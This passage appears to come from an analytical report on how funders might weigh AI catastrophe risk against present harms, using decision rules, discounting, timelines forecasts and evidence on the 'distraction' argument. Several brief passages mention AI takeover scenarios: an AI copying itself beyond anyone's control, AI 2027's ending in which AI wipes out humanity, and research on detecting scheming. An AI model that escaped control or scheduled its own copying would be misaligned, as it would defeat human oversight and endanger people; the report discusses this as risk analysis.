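If critics mean the chance of a catastrophe, the charge fails at the estimates most doomers give. A risk of 1 to 10 percent is far larger than the mugger's 1 in 10 quadrillion. According to the forum post, jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million crashes fatally because of it. Airlines still train every pilot for engine failure, and nobody considers that a mugging. Under the post's suggested rule, a risk of one in a million or more should never raise this worry. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent for extinction by AI is 3,800 times that threshold. A critic may still find 0.38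 percent absurd, but would need evidence about AI to show that the estimate is too high.

The charge is more serious when it concerns the effect of a single donation. The table below assumes, like Greaves and MacAskill, that $1 billion removes 1 percent of the danger, and that smaller sums remove a proportionate share:

| Donation | Chance of averting extinction if the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 10% |
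|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| $1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| $100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A person who gives $10,000 will almost certainly make no difference, even if the danger is large. Kosonen uses the 1 in 10 billion figure, and even the forum post defending work on small risks calls a probability of that size "reasonably pascalian". A funder with $100 million is in the position of Programme B if the risk is 0.1 percent, but clears Buffon's threshold if the risk is slightly above 10 percent.

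Kosonen answers that donors should consider what they achieve together. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and we have a million cheap interceptors, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance of stopping it. If people judged each launch separately and ignored chances below 1 in 100,000, they would launch none, although launching them all would have a more than 99 percent chance of success.

A reader of the summary objects that a donor can't choose the donors' combined chance of success, because no donor controls what the others do. This is a good objection for one person with $10,000. But a government deciding whether to launch all the interceptors does control the combined chance, and a foundation planning ten years of grants controls it to a lesser degree. The small donor can also use the comparison with voting. In an election with more than 10 million voters, the chance of casting the deciding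 vote is usually below one in a million, yet most of us don't think people who vote for the public good are being conned.

But people can calculate a voter's chance from past elections, and nobody can do the same for AI safety. A commenter on the forum post, addressed as Richard in the replies, suggests that the evidence behind a probability matters more than its size. If astronomers had good data showing that a telescope had a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction, he would take the estimate at face value. He would call a probability Pascalian when it is more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. By that test, a donor's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is much easier to call Pascalian than a pilot's chance of preventing a crash, because it depends on an untested guess about what $1 billion would achieve.

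Other commenters offer two practical tests. The first is whether the same reasoning supports the opposite action equally well. The mugger's offer fails this test because an unseen rival might reward Pascal for refusing, and Pascal has no more reason to believe the mugger than to believe in the rival. Safety research passes if there is evidence that it is more likely to help than to speed up dangerous AI. The second test is how fast an estimate falls under criticism. If a minute of argument lowers it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, another minute lowers it to 0.01 percent, and five more objections remain, the funder should guess where the estimate would end up and use that.

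### Maximin and the precautionary principle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among the four main challenges to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. One response is to use a rule that needs no probabilities, such as maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

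A funder that uses maximin can stop arguing about p(doom), but it ignores anything it knows about how likely the outcomes are. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that someone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. Maximin is more extreme than fanaticism in this respect, because a fanatic needs a bigger gain to make up for a smaller probability, while a follower of maximin treats a one-in-a-trillion disaster exactly like a likely one.

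The precautionary principle covers several rules with a similar aim. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stricter versions would forbid an activity until its proponents prove it is safe.

In a 2006 article, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed conditions, borrowed from John Rawls, for when precaution should take the form of maximin. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner also required the possible outcomes to be realistic, which rules out threats from muggers who claim magical powers.

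A temporary ban on building superintelligence meets some of these conditions. Extinction is unacceptable, and estimates that range from 0.12 to 20 percent are unreliable. Pinker and Alexander disagree in part about whether the threat is realistic. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because many people care a lot about what advanced AI might bring. A patient with an incurable disease, for example, could lose their only chance of a cure.

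In his 2020 article *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general. He then describes four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is so likely or so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already favour eliminating it. In the third, the distribution of outcomes has a "fat tail", so that extreme disasters are not much rarer than moderate ones. In the fourth, regulators can't assign probabilities at all. In these last two situations, he thinks regulators face a difficult choice if removing the danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains.

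### When caution has its own worst case

Sunstein has also argued for many years that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation creates risks too. For example, suppose a ten-year pause in AI development delays medical advances that would have saved two million lives a year, so that 20 million more people die. To save as many lives in expectation, the pause would have to lower the chance of eight billion deaths by 0.25 percentage points. Lowering it by a full point would save 80 million lives and make the pause clearly worthwhile, but lowering it by only 0.1 points would save 8 million, and the pause would do more harm than good.

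Someone who uses maximin can't avoid this comparison by pointing to extinction, because a pause might also lead to extinction. During the pause, a plague that AI-designed vaccines might have stopped could kill everyone, or a secret project with fewer safeguards could build the first superintelligence. If both options could end in extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer either. The case for precaution is much better when delay does little harm. For example, making a company test its agents in a secure environment for a month before releasing them would sacrifice very little, even if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

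### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a conclusion almost as extreme as maximin without giving up expected values. In a 2009 article on climate change, he asked how much people should sacrifice now in order to have a little more to live on in an uncertain future. His "dismal theorem" is that, on certain assumptions, there is no limit. In a simple version, the assumptions imply that

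E[1/*C*²] = ∞.

*C* is future consumption as a share of today's, and E is the average over all possible futures. The term 1/*C*² is the value of one more dollar in each future, compared with its value today. This value rises as people become poorer, quadrupling when consumption halves.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that people lose 90 percent of their consumption, a 1 percent chance that they lose 99 percent, a 0.1 percent chance that they lose 99.9 percent, and so on. An extra dollar is worth 100 times as much in the mildest of these disasters, 10,000 times as much in the next and a million times as much in the one after that. Multiplying these values by their probabilities gives 10, 100 and 1,000. Each disaster is ten times rarer than the one before but adds ten times as much to the average, so the total grows without limit as more disasters are included. Weitzman thought we should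 expect fat tails like this one when we have too few observations to know how bad things can get.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Besides a fat tail, it requires the loss to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would give up almost everything to remove any chance of extinction, however small, and they don't behave that way. If the loss has a ceiling, the average loss is finite. For example, if each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of all Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, and removing a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all would justify spending up to $3.4 million.

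Weitzman agreed that some ceiling was necessary, but warned that the results depend heavily on where economists put it. His warning also applies to estimates of how bad an AI catastrophe would be. If a funder counts only people now alive, the ceiling is eight billion deaths, but if it also counts future people, the ceiling may be trillions of times higher, or there may be none. A tiny probability of catastrophe can then dominate the funder's whole budget.

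### The rules on one example

The choice between Programmes A and B shows how much depends on the rule. The table assumes that the chance of extinction is 5 percent before the funder does anything:

| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | B | 8,000 expected lives are more than 1,000 |
| Expected value, with a ceiling on the loss equal to 500 million deaths | A | B is worth only 500 lives |
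| Ignore any change in probability below 1 in 100,000 | A | B's effect counts as zero |
| Ignore any outcome with a probability below 1 in 100,000 | B | Extinction is far above the threshold under both programmes |
| Maximin | No decision | Extinction is possible under both |
| Precautionary principle, with Gardiner's conditions | No decision | The probabilities are known, and neither programme removes the threat |

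A threshold can therefore lead to either programme. It leads to A only if the funder applies the threshold to its own effect on the catastrophe rather than to the catastrophe itself, and that version would also rule out launching the asteroid interceptors. Supporters of thresholds should say which version they intend.

Maximin would favour B if B eliminated the risk of extinction instead of only reducing it. It would do so even if that risk were one in a trillion, when B would save less than a hundredth of a life in expectation. Maximin is therefore extreme if a programme can reduce the danger to zero and useless otherwise, and no programme on offer could do that for the risk from AI.

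If the funder doesn't know how well B works, it might estimate that B cuts the risk by anywhere between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100,000. B is then worth between 80 and 80,000 lives. A cautious funder could judge each programme by the bottom of its range and choose A. This rule uses what the funder knows about probability, which maximin doesn't, but the choice depends on how low the funder sets the bottom of the range.

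### Which rule suits whom

Expected value suits governments and large foundations, which make many decisions and can often estimate the probabilities. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want us to maximize expected value consistently over a long series of choices, because good and bad luck tend to even out. That argument is much weaker for programmes like B, because it would take about 700,000 independent ones to have an even chance of averting one catastrophe. A funder is misusing expected value if it could divide its probability by a million and still reach the same decision, because the decision then depends entirely on the size of the prize.

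A private donor who wants to be fairly sure of helping someone can reasonably set a minimum probability that their own gift will make a difference. Nobody is obliged to give $10,000 to a cause where it will almost certainly achieve nothing. But the donor misuses this threshold if they dismiss a 5 percent risk of catastrophe because their own contribution is small, or if they reject each part of a policy that they would support as a whole.

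Maximin and strict precaution suit a regulator who must approve or block something irreversible, has no credible probabilities, and would lose little by waiting. Regulators misuse these rules if they list the dangers of going ahead but not the dangers of delay. They also misuse them if their worst case has no realistic chain of events behind it, since anyone can imagine a worse outcome.

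## Allow for how soon the harm would come

A funder might spend very different amounts on two equally likely and equally bad catastrophes, one coming in 2027 and the other in 2050, for four reasons. First, economists usually discount later harms, meaning they give them less weight. Second, a remedy may take years to prepare. Third, waiting may show whether the danger is real. Fourth, people can repair only some harms afterwards.

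A risk can be important even if the harm is far off. If a remedy takes 30 years to prepare, a danger 30 years away is already urgent.

### Discounting

To discount a harm at 2 percent a year, a funder divides it by 1.02 once for each year of delay. A harm 25 years away then gets 61 percent (1/1.02²⁵) of the weight of the same harm today. At 7 percent a year, it gets 18 percent.

| Years until the harm | Weight at 2% a year | Weight at 7% a year |
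|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 82% |
| 8 | 85% | 58% |
| 25 | 61% | 18% |
| 100 | 14% | 0.1% |

For a catastrophe within the next 25 years, the choice of discount rate matters much less than how likely the catastrophe is. Even at the higher rate of 7 percent, a million deaths in 25 years weigh as much as 184,000 deaths today. At that rate, a catastrophe 25 years away weighs about a quarter as much as one 3 years away. By comparison, the worried and sceptical groups in the 2023 forecasting debate ended up more than a hundredfold apart on the probability of catastrophe.

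Not all the reasons for discounting future harm apply to deaths. Money earns interest, so $184 million invested at 7 percent will pay for $1 billion of repairs in 25 years. People may also be richer by then, so losing a dollar would hurt them less. And something else might prevent the harm or kill its victims first. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a discount rate can represent the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. It puts the discount rates that the US and British governments use at roughly 2 to 4 percent.

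A further and the most disputed reason is pure time preference, which means giving a harm less weight only because it comes later, even if it is just as certain and its victims are no richer. Suppose someone buries a canister of poison that will leak and kill one child, either in 10 years or in 60. With a pure time preference of 2 percent a year, the later death counts for 37 percent as much as the earlier one. Many philosophers reject this because the second child loses just as much as the first.

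Defenders of discounting answer that most people prefer benefits sooner, and that a democratic government should respect what its citizens want. This argument is reasonable for a person's own pleasures but much weaker when somebody else would die. A funder can discount repair bills at the rate its investments earn, and discount deaths only for the chance that they won't happen.

Interest gives the funder a reason to wait. At 7 percent a year, $1 million grows to $5.4 million in 25 years and might then save more lives. But the larger sum is useless if there is no longer time to prepare the remedy.

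### How long the remedy takes

Suppose a remedy takes 5 years to develop, and dangerous AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in 3 years, a 40 percent chance of arriving in 8 years and a 40 percent chance of arriving in 25 years. If the funder starts now, the remedy has an 80 percent chance of being ready in time, because it would be too late only if the AI arrived in 3 years. If the funder starts in 5 years, the remedy is ready in year 10, and the chance falls to 40 percent.

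Planning around the average date would be a mistake. The average here is 13.8 years (0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 25), but a funder that started in year 8 and finished in year 13 would be too late in 60 percent of cases.

The deadline for a remedy may also come before anyone is hurt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, distinguishes the date when an AI reaches some level of ability from the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A remedy has to be ready by the point of no return. If an AI could copy itself beyond anyone's control months before it did visible damage, a funder that planned its work by counting back from the date of the damage would start too late.

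### What waiting teaches

Waiting can save money if the danger turns out not to exist. Suppose the remedy costs $20 million and is worth $100 million if the danger is real and the remedy is ready in time. The funder can start now or wait 5 years and learn for certain whether the danger is real.

If it starts now, it pays the $20 million either way and has an 80 percent chance of being in time. If it waits, there is a 20 percent chance that dangerous AI has already arrived, in which case it spends nothing. Otherwise it has an even chance of finishing in time, so if the danger is real, the programme is worth $50 million − $20 million = $30 million.

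| Chance that the danger is real | Start now | Wait 5 years, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$4 million | $4.8 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $12 million |
| 80% | $44 million | $19.2 million |

The funder should wait if it thinks the chance that the danger is real is below about 36 percent, and start now if it thinks the chance is higher. A quicker remedy would strengthen the case for waiting. But the example assumes that the funder will know in 5 years whether the danger is real, which won't happen unless someone pays for the tests.

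### Harm that people can't undo

Waiting is much less risky when people can reverse the harm, because the delay then costs only the damage done in the meantime.

A permanent loss adds a cost every year, so its total depends on the discount rate. Losing $5 million a year for five years costs $25 million before discounting. Losing $5 million a year forever costs $250 million at a discount rate of 2 percent ($5 million / 0.02), or $71 million at 7 percent. At a rate of zero the total has no limit, which is one reason people who refuse to discount care so much about permanence.

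Present harms can be permanent for their victims. A man who spends two years in prison because facial recognition software misidentified him never gets those years back. But the police can stop using the software, whereas nobody would be left to fix the cause of an extinction. Some smaller steps are irreversible too. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, the company can't recall the copies.

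### When forecasters expect powerful AI

The example with three arrival dates needs real forecasts, which people in the field call timelines. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, now expects powerful AI very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The experts and superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May gave much later dates for a different milestone:

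| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
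| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI on sale: better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100. If it comes, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100. If it comes, the median year is 2047 |

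The experts' median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, so taking the two medians at face value gives about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50) and a 20 percent chance by 2039.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is at least as hard to achieve as the institute's AGI, although a company could have one internally before anyone sold it. The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, which matters now that the heads of several companies have called for a slowdown. The institute's survey also closed six months before the evidence that changed the project's forecast appeared.

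That evidence came from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying how AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, progress on Anthropic's own index of its models' abilities has run at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On that guess, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, since four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

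Outsiders can't fully check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarizes the sceptics' case. Ramez Naam argued in September that AI automates only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability should produce a smaller speed-up, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's figures count against his last point, but diminishing returns could still prevent the acceleration from compounding.

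The forecasts also depend heavily on what people believe about the present. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple method for predicting an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses in August were that AI already made those engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. On those guesses, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times the engineers' unaided speed, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in spring 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, the date moves to late 2027. If the doubling time stays at 5 months but AI made engineers only 4 percent faster in August, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo considers possible, the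 date moves to 2030.

The project's forecasts have moved back and forth. In January 2026 its members expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. A date that can move three years in three months is a poor basis for a fixed plan, even though people should change their minds when evidence arrives.

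Forecasters who expected slower progress have done worse recently. The institute's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would manage software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. That is a good reason to lean towards earlier dates than the institute's medians. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that no group's forecasts are especially reliable, and accuracy over 18 months is weak evidence that a group's forecasts for 2039 will be right.

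### Two accounts of the pace

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI agents that take over coding and then AI research, which leads to superintelligence within months. They wrote one ending in which the AI wipes out humanity and another in which people slow down in time. They said they were trying to predict the future and weren't recommending anything. In a note added that November, they said 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and their medians were somewhat later. But Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

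They have since graded their forecast, judging in August that the world was moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. In November they estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. They now recommend an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and warn that China could probably steal the methods for training a superhuman AI researcher.

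Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk, set out the opposing view in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, can transform society without behaving like a separate, superintelligent species. Those technologies took decades to change how people live. On this account, a company's breakthrough would not transform society overnight, and governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from accidents and misuse. According to their *At a glance*, they returned to policy in May 2026 with an essay questioning whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention.

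They have also become more explicit about what could prove them wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said their framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. In a later note on Anthropic's figures for how much research its AI leads, he argued that handing tasks to AI is very different from an intelligence explosion. He pointed out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need people, and that the benefits to users remain unclear.

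METR's report gives some support to each side. Users of Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's progress only doubled. Even if the employees exaggerated, the gap fits Narayanan's claim that faster tasks don't bring equally fast progress. People also remained in control of the research, but progress still doubled, so the human bottleneck has not prevented a large acceleration.

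A funder can find some priorities that both accounts support, although Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that a middle ground between the two is hard to find. Narayanan thinks a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people could upset the balance of control, and that regulating such a loop would be better than limiting computing power. The AI Futures Project also fears this loop most. Independent measurement of how close companies are to it would therefore be useful whichever account is right. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about its speed and scale, and the remaining disagreement between the two accounts is mostly about speed.

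### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

Some people argue that a funder should plan mainly for short timelines even if they aren't the most likely. Each dollar spent now matters more if dangerous AI is only 3 years away, because few others will act in time. If it is 25 years away, other people will have time to work on it, with more money and better knowledge.

The funder can test this by multiplying each probability by how much good a dollar would do. Suppose a dollar spent now would do five times as much good if AI arrives in 3 years as it would if AI arrives in 25, and three times as much if it arrives in 8:

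| Arrival | Probability | Good per dollar | Weight | Weight if a fifth of the work can finish in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 8 years | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 25 years | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The short timeline does deserve more weight than its 20 percent probability, and it gets 38 percent of the total in the first set of weights. But the 8-year timeline still gets the most, and the short one gets only 11 percent if little can be finished in 3 years. People who plan as if 2027 were certain ignore the weight on the other timelines.

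A new theory of how to align AI may take more than a year or two to develop, but companies could tighten security or admit outside inspectors within months, and governments could agree on what would trigger a pause. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make a superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well. He reports that Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If they are right, the best response to the shortest timelines is to slow AI development.

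Mowshowitz also rejects any plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027. A funder that spends everything preparing for that year will have nothing left for 2035, and will find it harder to persuade people a second time if the year passes without those events.

### Harm that builds up every year

Present harms are urgent in their own right. Fraud victims lose money this year whatever happens in 2050, and a programme to stop the fraud can start saving money almost immediately. If it would save $5 million a year, delaying it for 5 years costs $25 million.

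The funder should compare that with the cost of putting off safety work. In the earlier example, a 5-year delay lowers the chance of having the remedy in time from 80 to 40 percent. If a timely remedy is worth $100 million in expectation, the delay costs $40 million, and the funder should start the safety work first. If it is worth $50 million, the delay costs $20 million, and the fraud programme should come first. The two amounts are equal when a timely remedy is worth $62.5 million.

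So the earliest harm isn't always the one to tackle first. The order depends on how much damage it would do to delay work on each harm. If a harm is already happening, the funder can measure that damage instead of guessing it.

### The cost of delaying AI's benefits

In the earlier example of a ten-year pause, each year of delay led to two million deaths that medical advances would have prevented. At that rate, a six-month pause would lead to one million deaths. It would save more lives than that if it lowered the chance of eight billion deaths by more than 0.0125 percentage points.

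The answer can be less favourable if we count prosperity as well as lives. The Effective Altruism Forum post on the AI dilemma extends a model by Charles Jones. It assumes that advanced AI would raise yearly economic growth from 2 to 30 percent but carry a 1 percent risk of extinction each year it runs. In this model, a six-month pause for safety research would cut the yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent.

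In the cases the post examines, the pause raises welfare only if people keep gaining a lot from extra wealth and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. The largest gain is 3.27 percent in the value of the future, while the losses are around 0.4 percent. People who soon have all the wealth they want would switch the AI off earlier, so they gain less from making each year of running it safer. A higher discount rate makes the pause less beneficial because it gives more weight to the growth people miss at the start.

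The author cautions against taking these numbers literally. The model assumes that six months of research would make AI 5 or 10 percent safer, and nobody knows whether it would. The model also treats a pause as going without advanced AI altogether. But a pause on training more powerful models would leave existing ones in use, so hospitals and laboratories would lose only the extra benefit of the next models.

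## Check whether attention to catastrophe displaces work on present harms

Critics of doomers often make the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention or resources away from present harms. If they are right, a grant for work on catastrophe reduces the help available to people such as fraud victims and job applicants rejected by biased software.

Displacement is hard to see because spending on present harms can grow and still be lower than it would otherwise have been. Suppose a ministry raises this spending from $10 million to $12 million in the year it starts a programme on catastrophic risk. Its accounts don't show how much it would have spent on present harms without the programme. If that amount was $15 million, the programme displaced $3 million. If it was $10 million, the alarm about catastrophe brought in an extra $2 million for present harms.

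### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from editorials, interviews and blog posts. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has the four effects listed below, and its second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. They ask three questions about each effect:

| Claimed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
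|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry | Not shown. Investment could support work on both kinds of harm |
| Tech executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Partly. They are prominent, but academics, politicians and others also take part | Probably not. They already had power and money | It could |
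| Companies frame the debate around future risks | Limited evidence | Unlikely. OpenAI whistleblowers complained that it stopped staff from reporting risks at all | Somewhat, if companies also played down present harms |
| Legislators concentrate on future AI | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise, because more attention to one danger need not mean less for another, and some work may even address both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues, as Kasirzadeh does, that present harms can raise existential risk. But Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning toxic and biased text out of training data may do nothing to stop a rogue AI. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported".

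One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause. That is a reason to check their examples, and some are weak. They base their conclusion about legislators mainly on one governor and one president. They also found no evidence that talk of extinction attracts investment, but it still might. They show that critics haven't proved their case, though the critics could still be right.

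"Attention" in this argument can mean public concern, news coverage, funding or legislation. Each can change without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part more than once. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

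One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

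The headlines about existential threats did make people more worried about catastrophe. On a scale of 1 to 5, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The same headlines had these effects on ratings of present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
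| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. By convention, researchers treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested many hypotheses, which makes some large changes likely to appear by chance.

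Only one of these changes is negative, whereas most would be if reading about extinction distracted people from present harms. In the second study, participants who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third study, the rating was slightly higher. Participants in that study also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

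In their results, Hoes and Gilardi report only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious claim than their title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments support that claim well, since people who read an alarming headline about extinction do not usually stop caring about bias.

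However, participants could rate every danger as serious without choosing between them, whereas a ministry with one free inspector has to decide where to send her. Reading five headlines is also a weak substitute for following three years of news. And the participants were members of the public, not the editors, funders and legislators who decide what gets covered, funded and made law. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted.

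### What journalists cover

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to find 16,312 English-language news articles that reported a negative impact of AI. Outlets in 27 countries published the articles online between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6 percent) covered risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 percent covered legal and rights issues, such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7.24 percent covered existential risk.

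So small a share of the coverage is unlikely to have crowded out most reporting on present harms. The critics have a better case on environmental harm, which appeared in 1.86 percent of the articles, about a quarter as often as existential risk. But the low figure doesn't show that journalists would have written more about energy and water if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The study also combines articles from before and after the open letters of 2023, so it can't show whether coverage changed after them. Allaham and colleagues could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, and GPT-4o plainly miscategorized about 15 percent of a test sample. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found a similar emphasis on social harms and misuse in six countries, but it used the same news database and covered the same period, so it is not independent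 confirmation. Both samples end two years before Coxon's resignation, and coverage in autumn 2026 may be very different.

### Where research and money go

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. "Ethics" papers covered harms to people, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, while "safety" papers covered aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems.

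| Type of paper | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Safety research overtook ethics research, even though the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled and their share of all papers rose slightly. Silva also reports that ethics fell to 4.2 percent of papers at the seven mainstream conferences, which exclude the three devoted to ethics. Only about 60 percent of ethics papers appeared at mainstream conferences between 2020 and 2022, which would put their share there at roughly 3 percent in 2020, so the fall was probably from a later peak.

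A rise in safety research is a poor measure of how much attention extinction gets, because most of the new research isn't about catastrophe. Nearly three-quarters of it is about studying what happens inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and training them to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers are mainly about controlling AI systems, detecting scheming, testing for dangerous capabilities or preventing biological attacks.

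Silva has better evidence of neglect than of displacement. Only 11 percent of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers, and no safety paper names Black communities. Some of that gap exists because Silva instructed the model to put most papers on social bias in the ethics group. But funders of safety research still shouldn't assume that it will benefit victims of discrimination.

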